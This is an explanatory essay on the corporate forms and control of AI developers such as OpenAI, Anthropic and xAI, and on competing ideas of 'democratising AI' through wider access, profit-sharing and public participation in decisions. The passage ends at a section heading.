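# Democratising AI and the corporate form of AI developers: public-benefit corporations, nonprofit control and the OpenAI restructuring

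## Who controls an AI company: the background

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, build many of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their directors and managers decide what these systems may do, who can use them, how much risk to take in building them and where the profits go. These decisions also affect people who neither own shares in the companies nor work for them. This raises the questions of what gives a few companies the right to decide what advanced AI is for, and who can restrain them.

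People who call for AI to be "democratised" do not all want the same thing. They can mean widening who uses AI, who develops it, who profits from it or who makes decisions about it. A company can do one of these without doing the others. For example, it can let millions of people use a model through a free chatbot without giving them any say in decisions about the model.

Another response relies on the developers' own legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. At Anthropic, trustees without a financial stake elect most of the directors. In both cases, the way the company divides power among owners, directors and managers is meant to hold it to a public purpose. This section explains the terms needed to judge whether that can work, starting with how an ordinary company differs from these two.

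### The ordinary corporation

A corporation is an organisation that can own property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name, because the law treats it as a person. Shareholders put in money and receive shares, which usually carry a claim on profits and a vote. They elect a board of directors but do not run the company themselves. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger. The chief executive and other managers manage everything else. The founding legal document, called the charter or certificate of incorporation, states the company's purpose and the rights of its shares.

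The most powerful shareholders in a young technology company are mostly its investors. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups, usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which carry extra privileges. Together these firms often hold most of the votes. Managers answer to directors, who answer to whoever holds a majority of the votes, so the firms can influence who manages the company, what it spends and whether it sells itself to a larger one.

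Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else, which in an ordinary corporation means the company and its shareholders. Courts will rarely second-guess a board that delays a product or turns away a lucrative customer, provided the board informs itself, has no conflict of interest and can connect the choice to the company's long-run value. Directors have less discretion when the company is for sale, because a board that sells control for cash must seek the best price it can reasonably get. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Musk's purchase of Twitter as the example. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

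A company's charter can separate control from ownership of profits by creating share classes with different voting and economic rights. SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each, which it sold to the public, and Class B shares with ten. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists about 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares in October 2026, so Class B makes up 39% of the shares and about 87% of the votes. *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026) puts Musk's holding at about 45% of the company and 82% of the votes. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so in practice nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

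Such structures used to be unusual. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Big investors have opposed the practice for years but keep buying the shares. In Ritter's data, technology companies that listed with two classes since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns may explain why shareholders put up with founder control, but they don't show how it affects anyone else.

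The United States has no general federal corporate law. Each state writes its own, and courts settle disputes among a company's shareholders, directors and managers by the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever it does business. Most large American companies choose Delaware, whose specialist court, the Court of Chancery, has decided many cases on what directors owe and to whom. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties, even though Anthropic has its offices in San Francisco.

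A company can also change its state of incorporation, as SpaceX did when it moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Occhino reports that SpaceX's charter requires shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration. It also allows only investors with at least 3% of the stock, a stake that costs tens of billions of dollars, to bring derivative suits. In these suits, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. Before SpaceX's listing, California's public pension fund and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State warned in a letter that no company had ever come to the US markets at such a scale with a structure so favourable to management.

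### Nonprofits, and a form in between

A nonprofit may earn a great deal of money, but it has no owners to whom it may distribute profits. It must use its assets for its stated purpose, and its directors owe their fiduciary duty to that purpose. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, compares the arrangement to a contract. OpenAI gained the usual advantages of a nonprofit, such as tax exemption, and in return committed to California and Delaware that it would pursue one mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

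A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out or sue its directors, so American law relies mainly on the state attorney general to oversee it. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, and can investigate a nonprofit and take it to court for diverting its assets. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, which gives the public a weak electoral link to what a nonprofit AI developer does. Frazier doubts that this link is enough. He argues that attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account, and that the fate of a developer like OpenAI should not rest with two of them. Yet Frazier also reports that OpenAI announced in May 2025, after talks with both offices, that its nonprofit would keep control of the business, which is a counterexample of sorts.

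A public-benefit corporation (PBC) falls between an ordinary corporation and a nonprofit. It has shareholders and may pay them profits, but its directors must by law balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are both PBCs. Publicly traded PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller.

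### The main developers in December 2026

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public-benefit corporation (PBC) that sells OpenAI's products and takes the investment. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. It does this through special voting rights rather than its stake, which was only 26% when the present structure took effect in October 2025.

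Anthropic is a single company with shares on the stock exchange. In the offering that closed on 20 November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The shares gave them a portion of the profits but very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document US law requires before such a sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, has the power to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

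xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, has changed form more often than any of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI developers' safety practices, records that xAI started as a standard company in Nevada, became a benefit corporation (that state's relative of the PBC) a month later, and dropped the status in May 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and which SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) describes as a Texas corporation under Musk's control. Even that may not last. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*, describes negotiations to merge SpaceX with Tesla, Musk's car company, possibly before the end of the year.

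Google and Meta are conventional corporations, with no public purpose written into their legal form. The founders of both companies kept voting control. Gerut (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta but holds 60.6% of the votes, enough to elect every director alone.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the directors |
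| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit parent over a PBC; no public listing yet | The nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC, on the stock exchange since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the co-founders' vote decides the rest |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation on the stock exchange since June 2026 | Elon Musk |
| Google | Ordinary corporation, under the listed parent company Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, through ten-vote shares |
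| Meta | Ordinary corporation, listed | Mark Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares |

Outside investors cannot elect a majority of the board at any of the five companies, so none of them fits the textbook picture of managers answering to a large body of shareholders. Comparing "mission-driven" developers with "shareholder-driven" ones is therefore misleading. The companies differ in who controls the board. At SpaceX, Google and Meta, the founders do, and they may use their votes as they please. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board chooses the directors, and at Anthropic, a trust chooses most of them. Both of these guardian bodies owe their duty to a mission.

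### Legitimacy, accountability and good outcomes

Whether a guardian body is an improvement depends on whether one wants good decisions or outside control over them. Suppose an AI company's directors learn that their newest model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and they rightly shelve it at a cost of billions. If these directors choose their own successors, publish no reasons and cannot be removed, nobody outside the board has any way to secure that decision or the next one.

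The board lacks accountability, a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. If the charter let shareholders dismiss the directors, the board would be accountable to the people who lost money when it shelved the model, and it might decide worse next time. Accountability is always to someone in particular, as Zuckerberg's directors are accountable to him. A power to dismiss also matters only to the extent that its holder can use it. Fan and Nguyen recount that when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

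Legitimacy, a separate matter again, is a body's right to make decisions that bind others, whether or not those decisions are good. The imaginary board decided how much danger the public should bear from a new weapon. Neither its wisdom nor a shareholder vote gave it the right to decide that for people who had no part in choosing it. An elected legislature would have had a far better claim to decide, even though it might have decided wrongly.

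Carmakers impose risks on pedestrians without asking for their consent, but they must follow safety rules made by elected governments, their customers can go elsewhere, and injured pedestrians can sue. These arrangements give a carmaker its right to decide. Much of the disagreement about AI developers is over whether similar arrangements already surround them or could be built in time. People who think so can treat the make-up of a board as mostly the investors' business, while people who don't will expect much more of the board or want someone else to make the decision.

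### Four positions

Some proposals would let many people use AI, build on it and share in the income from it, so that no single company's goals govern everyone's lives. Others would give members of the public a part in setting the rules that AI systems follow. A third group would change how the company itself is governed, through a charter, a nonprofit parent or an independent trust strong enough to overrule investors when profit and mission conflict. People who expect companies to break any such commitment under commercial pressure favour regulation or public ownership instead.

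Two proposals from legal scholars combine these positions in different ways. Fan and Nguyen would have the law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board, so that outside regulation would work through the company's own governance. Frazier would go further and let developers of the most advanced systems incorporate under a federal charter, so that Congress or another single national authority, rather than various state attorneys general, would approve their structure and hold them to their missions.

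## Democratising AI as wider access to its use, development and profits

Microsoft has used "democratising AI" to mean building AI into every application, while Stability AI, a British start-up, used it to mean letting anyone download its image generator. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) sorted such claims into four aims: democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance. Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about the other three, for example through legislation or citizens' assemblies.

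The first three aims are to widen access to AI tools, to the means of building them, and to the profits from them. Their supporters see access itself as a remedy for concentrated power, because people who have their own AI depend less on the company that made it.

### Use and development

The usual reason for widening the use of AI is that it is useful to people, including some who have few alternatives. Seger and colleagues mention medical advice for people who live far from a doctor or cannot afford one, and help with formal letters for people whose poor schooling has kept them from complaining. Developers also learn from wide use how their products fail in settings they would never have tested. Companies can widen use by cutting prices, simplifying interfaces and helping customers fit AI into their work, though some regions need better internet access first.

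Anthropic's Claude Corps is a current example. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic pays the programme's members and gives at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each, along with free credits for its model, Claude. The hosts get help they might not have been able to afford, and they also learn to work with Claude on terms that Anthropic sets.

An AI system can sometimes benefit many people even if only a few use it. A system that discovers drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to design toxins for chemical weapons. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few approved users could run such a system while everyone who needs the resulting medicines gets them.

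Opening AI development to more people may speed up progress, and outsiders who can examine a model may find flaws that its makers missed. A broader group of builders may also serve people whom the present developers, a narrow demographic, tend to overlook. More than 1,000 volunteers worked for a year to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, with coordination from the start-up Hugging Face and money from the French government. Companies and governments can also offer training, computing time, or tools that let people build applications without writing code.

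The most disputed method is to publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this "open-weight" model, study it and retrain it for a new purpose. Developers can also give partial access, such as by letting outsiders query a model on the company's computers or by giving the weights only to approved researchers. Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and American developers that keep their weights private have to compete with them.

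### The case for dispersing capability

In June 2026, as OpenAI announced that it had filed for a stock-market listing, its chief executive and chief scientist argued for wide access to AI. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to electricity in the rural United States of the 1920s. Power lines brought light at night, then pumps, refrigerators and radios, and the larger effects came from what people chose to do with electricity once many of them had it. On this view, people should have as much AI as they need and decide for themselves what it is for, and nobody at OpenAI needs to know.

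Altman and Pachocki also argue for wider access on safety grounds. They think concentrated power makes societies fragile, and that a small number of institutions should not control most of AI's capability or gains. If many people and countries have powerful AI, more of them can build defences against its misuse. TechRadar suspected that the statement's main purpose might be to make OpenAI look magnanimous before its stock market listing. The argument could be right even if that is true, and people who own no OpenAI shares also make it.

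Open-weight developers widen access to AI further than OpenAI does. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". If that AGI runs on OpenAI's computers, the company can raise its price, change its behaviour or cut a user off. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer later decides. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended publishing its model as an alternative to having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

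Mostaque also argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. This argument challenges voting as well as corporate control, because a vote imposes one decision on everybody, and a minority may lose every time. If Vietnamese developers can alter a model themselves, they can build what they want without first persuading a company in California or an international assembly, and other groups can make different choices.

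People who have the same weights still differ in power, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies, and the developer may already have a better, unreleased model. Advocates of access can answer by calling for wider access to computing power too, or for smaller models that run on ordinary machines. These measures would narrow the gap but hardly close it while only a few companies can afford the largest data centres.

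### Sharing the profits

Even people who never use an AI system could receive part of what it earns. Seger and colleagues give several reasons for sharing profits this way: to cushion workers who lose their jobs, to keep poorer countries from falling further behind, and to acknowledge the centuries of human writing and art from which AI models learn. The mechanisms for sharing profits differ in when the money is paid out and, above all, in who decides where it goes.

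A windfall clause is a company's voluntary but binding promise to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they pass a very high threshold. Seger and colleagues give the example of 1% of the world's economic output, which is more than $1 trillion and far beyond what any company has earned in a year. Because the threshold is so high, signing the clause has little expected cost while nobody knows which company, if any, will reach it. But a developer could also become one of the most profitable companies in history and owe nothing. Above the threshold, a body called the Distributor would choose the recipients, which could be charities, building projects or governments, so whoever appoints the Distributor would have much influence over where the money goes.

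The OpenAI Foundation has a shareholding instead, so its wealth rises with the company's value whether or not the company makes a profit. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times on the Foundation's tax filing. It gave about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That is about 0.025% of its assets, but the comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation started the year with only $14 million on hand and received its present stake in late October.

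Spending has since grown. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, which would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year. US law generally requires private foundations, such as the Gates Foundation, to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule does not cover it. If it did, the Foundation would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. The Foundation also has a practical reason to spend slowly, because most of its wealth is in shares that do not yet trade on a stock exchange.

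Anthropic announced its own Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, a month before its listing. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The board could then add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but it could also choose to add nothing. If those rises compound, the company would be worth 2.25 times the baseline after two of them, and the fund could hold 9%, a stake worth about four times as much as at the start.

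The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to workers displaced by AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money when it announced the plan. Limited liability companies also have to disclose less than charitable foundations do. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

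Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to donate. Together with the fund, these promises cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). But that total combines shares the company controls with the private wealth of people who can each favour different causes.

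A public dividend would let a legislature, rather than AI companies, decide who shares in AI's profits. EconoTimes describes an OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 that proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in assets likely to gain from AI's growth and could pay the returns to citizens, including those who own no investments. The paper left open where the fund's money would come from. The state could also tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Either way, the legislature could make every citizen eligible, so nobody would need a foundation's approval. But people in other countries would have no claim on the money unless the legislature gave them one.

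| Mechanism | When money becomes available | Who chooses the recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall clause | When a company's yearly profit passes a threshold, such as 1% of world output | The Distributor |
| OpenAI Foundation | When the Foundation makes grants from its wealth, which is mostly OpenAI shares | The Foundation's board and staff |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | When the fund uses its Anthropic shares | Anthropic, as the fund's owner, unless it hands the choice to others |
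| Co-founders' pledges | When each co-founder gives | Each co-founder |
| Public dividend | When a public fund earns returns, or the state collects a tax | A legislature, which could include every citizen |

### Where access falls short

Someone can use an AI system every day without having any influence over what its developer builds next. In the statement that promises everyone a personal AGI, Altman and Pachocki also say that OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher. They say AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and they expect such systems to set the pace of progress within a few years. The decision to build an automated researcher may affect everyone's safety and many people's jobs, but subscribing to ChatGPT gives users no vote on it.

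Defenders of access can reply that users have influence because they can leave. A company that ignores its customers loses them to a rival, and open-weight models make leaving easier by giving people something to build on. The threat of leaving works for features that customers notice and care about, such as price or privacy. It does much less for people who are not customers, such as a worker whose employer buys the system or someone who appears in a fake video made with it.

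Altman and Pachocki do not claim that access is enough. They call for an international organisation that could help coordinate developers and slow the most advanced work when necessary. They compare how society might cope with AI to the way seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests made cars broadly beneficial. The comparison is good, but it supports public rules at least as much as access, because a driving licence restricts who may use a car.

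Donors also keep control over how their gifts are used. In October 2025, OpenAI named two areas for the Foundation's initial $25 billion. By March 2026, the Foundation's plans for its next $1 billion also covered jobs, the economy and community programmes. The longer list may well be better, but the people it was meant to help had no vote on either list. State attorneys general can at least go to court to hold the Foundation to its charitable mission. Anthropic's fund is not a charity, so Anthropic could redirect the fund's money more freely, unless the fund's terms prevent this.

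The flexibility of voluntary giving is useful because nobody knows which workers AI will displace or how soon, and a company can send money abroad without waiting for a legislature to agree. Seger and colleagues also report a concern that taxation might not be enough if a few developers made enormous monopoly profits. These are good reasons to welcome the gifts. But workers who depend on them have no right to next year's payment, unlike citizens with a legal claim to a dividend, who would have that right at least until the legislature changed the law.

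### Stable Diffusion, a release that divided the four aims

In 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. The release clearly widened access to the use of AI, because the model ran on an ordinary consumer graphics card and many more people could use an image generator without a company's permission.

Stability AI's openness widened development just as quickly, and helped to undo a restriction set by Google. Google researchers had invented DreamBooth, a technique that adapts an image generator to a particular subject or style, but withheld the code because malicious people might use the resulting images to mislead viewers. Seger and colleagues recount that one person reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion within 11 days and then published it.

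Publishing the weights let others build on the model and earn money from it, but did not pay the artists whose pictures were used to train it. Developers could have paid them by licensing the pictures first, though Seger and colleagues note that this would not settle what artists should receive as a model continues to produce value.

The release of Stable Diffusion arguably made the governance of AI less democratic. People could use the model to make beautiful art, but also damaging fake images of real people. Seger observes in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?* that a company that objected to unelected control had decided on its own that everyone should have such a tool. The people who might appear in the fake images had no part in the decision.

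Stability AI's defenders can fairly reply that keeping the weights private would also have been one company's decision, and that no public body had asked for it. But releasing weights is harder to reverse, because a company can publish a private model later but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If the public later wanted restrictions, the release would have left little to restrict.

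Keeping weights private may also fail. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academics and others it approved case by case, but the weights leaked online within about a week. Foreign competition is another difficulty. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that open Chinese models will probably answer whatever a user asks, and she wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their safeguards to compete. An American law against releasing dangerous models would not stop Americans from downloading them from elsewhere.

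Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should take precedence when the four aims conflict. Societies restrict access to some medicines and weapons for good reasons, and on this view, publishing a model is democratic only if the people it affects would choose to have it published. Supporters of open release can accept that principle yet doubt that anyone can apply it. Stable Diffusion's effects crossed national borders, and no existing body could have asked everyone affected whether it should be released.

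## Democratising AI as a public share in decisions

Several AI developers have asked small samples of the public, often about a thousand people, how AI models should behave. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all tried some version of this. These exercises are early attempts at what Seger and colleagues call democratising governance.

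Consulting the public takes time and money, and the public may decide worse than experts would. Some supporters think consultation is still worthwhile because people who live with a system know things about it that its developers don't. If that were the only reason, a company with excellent market research could skip the consultation. The philosophical arguments for a public share in decisions concern who has the right to decide, so they are meant to hold even when a company has that research.

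### Everyone affected should have a say

The all-affected principle gives the simplest of these arguments:

1. People are entitled to a say in decisions that significantly affect their interests.
2. The decisions of leading AI developers significantly affect people who neither own these companies nor work for them.
3. So these people are entitled to a say in those decisions.

The opening premise is based on the idea that people are moral equals. If a translator's livelihood depends on a decision that others make without her, her interests count only as much as they choose.

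Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to vote on it. A new bakery may ruin the baker across the street, for example, but that baker gets no vote on whether it opens. Ovadya and colleagues leave open which decisions should be democratic, but they say the case is stronger when a decision harms or benefits third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. Releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon meets all three conditions. The choice of a chatbot's sense of humour probably meets none, at least if users can easily switch to another chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues think the conditions may also cover a developer's choice of organisational structure, so the public might have a claim to decide whether OpenAI should be a nonprofit.

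The principle becomes hard to apply when a decision could affect the whole world. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the voters before the vote. The only safe electorate includes everyone whom any of the options might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everyone alive. Decisions about advanced AI may in fact affect that many people, but the world's eight billion people have no common electoral roll, and many live under governments that might punish them for answering honestly. Equal votes also look odd when a decision could take away the livelihood of a call-centre worker in Manila while a pensioner in Oslo would lose nothing.

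Ovadya and colleagues favour sortition, the random selection of a representative group, because it works for a population of any size. It would make a global process affordable. But each person would have about a one in eight million chance of sitting on a global panel of 1,000 people. Supporters can answer that a jury also acts for people who do not sit on it. However, people accept juries partly because they are set up under their own laws, and a company's panel has no such legal basis.

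### Power that is wrong even when used kindly

Another argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, and especially from Philip Pettit. It concerns domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power:

1. It is wrong for anyone to hold the power to interfere in other people's lives at will, even if they use it kindly.
2. AI developers hold such a power over the people who use their systems or are subject to them.
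3. So those people are wronged until they can control that power.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) illustrates this with a benevolent dictator, whose subjects live well but have no guarantee that this will continue. The argument therefore applies to a well-meaning AI company as much as to a reckless one. It also counts against voluntary consultation. A developer that invites comments can choose whom to invite, ignore what they say and stop inviting them, so it keeps the same power over them. Maas and Moreno Inglés call this participation without "teeth".

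Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reach a similar conclusion using the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of domination. For Young, people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make it seem fairer to the members, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing.

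This result may show that people value being heard for its own sake. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may instead have tried some alternatives and found that the division was already the best available. In either case, a process that feels fair may still leave people without control, and a company could create that feeling of fairness at little cost.

The domination argument fits some people better than others. A developer can change a user's AI assistant overnight, and its software may determine whether a job applicant gets an interview. It has no comparable power over a farmer who never uses AI but could die in a pandemic that a model helped someone to start. Exposing the farmer to that risk without directing anything the farmer does is a different wrong from domination, possibly a worse one, and the all-affected principle covers it better.

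The remedy is also hard to apply worldwide. A body strong enough to control every developer on humanity's behalf would hold more power than any of them, and somebody would have to check it. If the United States government did this, people in Vietnam would be subject to a foreign state instead of a foreign company. Still, the argument requires control, which need not mean voting. Enforceable laws, a right to contest decisions and a real ability to leave would each reduce a developer's unchecked power.

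### The corporation as a political body

Some political theorists argue that a corporation is a kind of government. David Ciepley's *Beyond Public and Private* (2013) bases this argument on the corporate charter. When a state grants a charter, it creates a legal person that can outlive its founders and protect its assets from its shareholders' personal creditors. Ciepley argues that private contracts alone could not create such an entity, and that managers govern under an authority that comes from the state. If so, the public that grants the authority may also set terms for its use.

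Critics reply that a charter is little more than a registration, available to anyone for a small fee. Delaware, which has about a million inhabitants, chartered OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic. Even if Ciepley is right, only those inhabitants, or perhaps Americans generally, would have a claim to set the companies' terms, and someone in Kenya would not.

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes employers' power over workers as a form of government. Employers give orders, watch whether workers obey and punish those who don't. They sometimes also punish workers for what they say or do outside work. Anderson calls this government private because workers have no standing to demand a say in it. As a remedy, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras proposes in *Firms as Political Entities* (2017) that companies have two chambers, like many parliaments, with one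 representing shareholders and the other workers. Major decisions would need a majority in both.

These arguments support giving power to employees, who are a small and unusual part of the public that AI affects. OpenAI's employees showed how much power they already had in November 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Altman back. Nobody outside the company had a comparable way to take part. Extending the argument to everyone else requires showing that an AI company governs people who do not work for it.

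The philosopher Seth Lazar's work on algorithmic power helps fill this gap. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain it, governing means implementing and enforcing an institution's norms, and people can do this through AI systems. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests enforces a rule in millions of conversations, probably more consistently than any police force could. Lazar asks whether those who hold such power exercise it legitimately, and whether they are the right people to hold it. A company can improve its procedures by publishing its rules, applying them evenly and hearing appeals, but this doesn't give it the authority to make the rules.

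Authority of this kind usually comes from a political community, but the users of a global model belong to nearly two hundred countries. A rule about how a chatbot should discuss gay rights might have majority support in one country and almost none in another. Lazar's questions still apply, but no existing community could answer them for all of these users.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

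In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment.

One objection is that the demand has weak grounds. Participation is expensive and slow, and it can lead to less well-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, Himmelreich accepts that coercive power, a pervasive impact on people's lives or involvement in a cooperative system could justify it, but he argues that AI itself brings none of these. For example, when a court uses software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, the coercion comes from the court and predates the software.

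Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts now rely on it and nobody can opt out of them all. This uses "coerce" too loosely, since few people would say that power stations coerce them, even though nobody can easily opt out of electricity. But dependence is a common reason for public control of utilities, so the reply might be stronger without the claim about coercion.

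Wielinga and Buijsman respond more convincingly that social networks and search engines affect millions of lives and could not exist in their present form without their algorithms. In these cases, no older institution merely adopted AI as a tool. OpenAI and Anthropic fit Himmelreich's account even less well, since making AI is their main business.

Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant because they overlap with existing ways of governing. Ovadya and colleagues answer that governments are slow, that developers know more about their own systems, and that AI's risks cross borders. These points show that governments leave gaps, but not that a company's panel can fill them, since a panel without the power to stop a release cannot replace a regulator that has that power.

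Participation can be unjust as well as wasteful, because the most marginalised people often lack the time, money and connections to take part. A process meant to empower them may then amplify the voices of people who are better off. Wielinga and Buijsman see the same danger, and add that a company could exploit participants by using their knowledge to sell its product more easily. They propose paying people for their time, but accept that someone else would have to represent the interests of those who are too ill to take part. Maas and Moreno Inglés would limit the burden by including representative groups instead of everybody.

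Another objection is that broad participation is "morally myopic", meaning that it creates oversights and moral problems of its own. A 2025 OpenAI survey may be an example. Participants compared individual chatbot answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that they might approve of erotic content, for instance, without considering children's safety. A citizens' assembly can reduce this problem by giving its members expert evidence and several days to discuss it. The objection therefore applies more to quick surveys than to participation in general.

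Finally, Himmelreich argues that democracy is the wrong response to the injustices that make people demand it. A majority could approve a discriminatory policing system. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that a democratically approved system can still oppress people. They want oppressed groups to be guaranteed representation and their views to be given due weight by decision-makers. This would help, though a minority with guaranteed seats can still lose the vote. Himmelreich's objection has less force against the argument from domination, in which the lack of control is itself the injustice and gaining control is the remedy.

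Himmelreich does not oppose democratic control of AI, but he would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding more public participation. His critics accept some of this. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that participation is not enough by itself, and would legally require an independent specialist in every design process to check whom the developer includes and what it does with their input. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common sceptical arguments are misconceptions, but allow that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

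### What OpenAI learned from its grants

OpenAI's nonprofit began its experiments in May 2023 with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each design a democratic process and test it on at least 500 people. OpenAI supplied a list of questions, such as when an assistant should give medical advice or emotional support, though teams could also write their own. The grants covered only how models behave. OpenAI described the grants as a complement to government regulation and did not intend to be bound by the results, "at least for now".

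Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the ten recipients. Every guideline produced by the American participants of one team, Collective Dialogues, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on the divisive subject of vaccine information. But a few people in each session thought it wrong to restrict which questions an assistant could answer, and they strongly disagreed with the majority's choices.

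Other findings make such percentages harder to interpret. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access. In the Philippines, a team had trouble transcribing discussions because speech-recognition software worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages. A company that wanted to act on public opinion would have to decide which day's results to use and how to correct for the people it had missed.

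OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for large groups to make decisions. In June 2023, the two organisations asked members of the American public to rank the risks of AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* presents the ranking as an input to the company's safety tests and its criteria for releasing models. The exercise came closer than the grants to the decisions that matter most for safety, but participants could only say which dangers worried them and had no vote on whether to release a model.

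### A constitution written with the public

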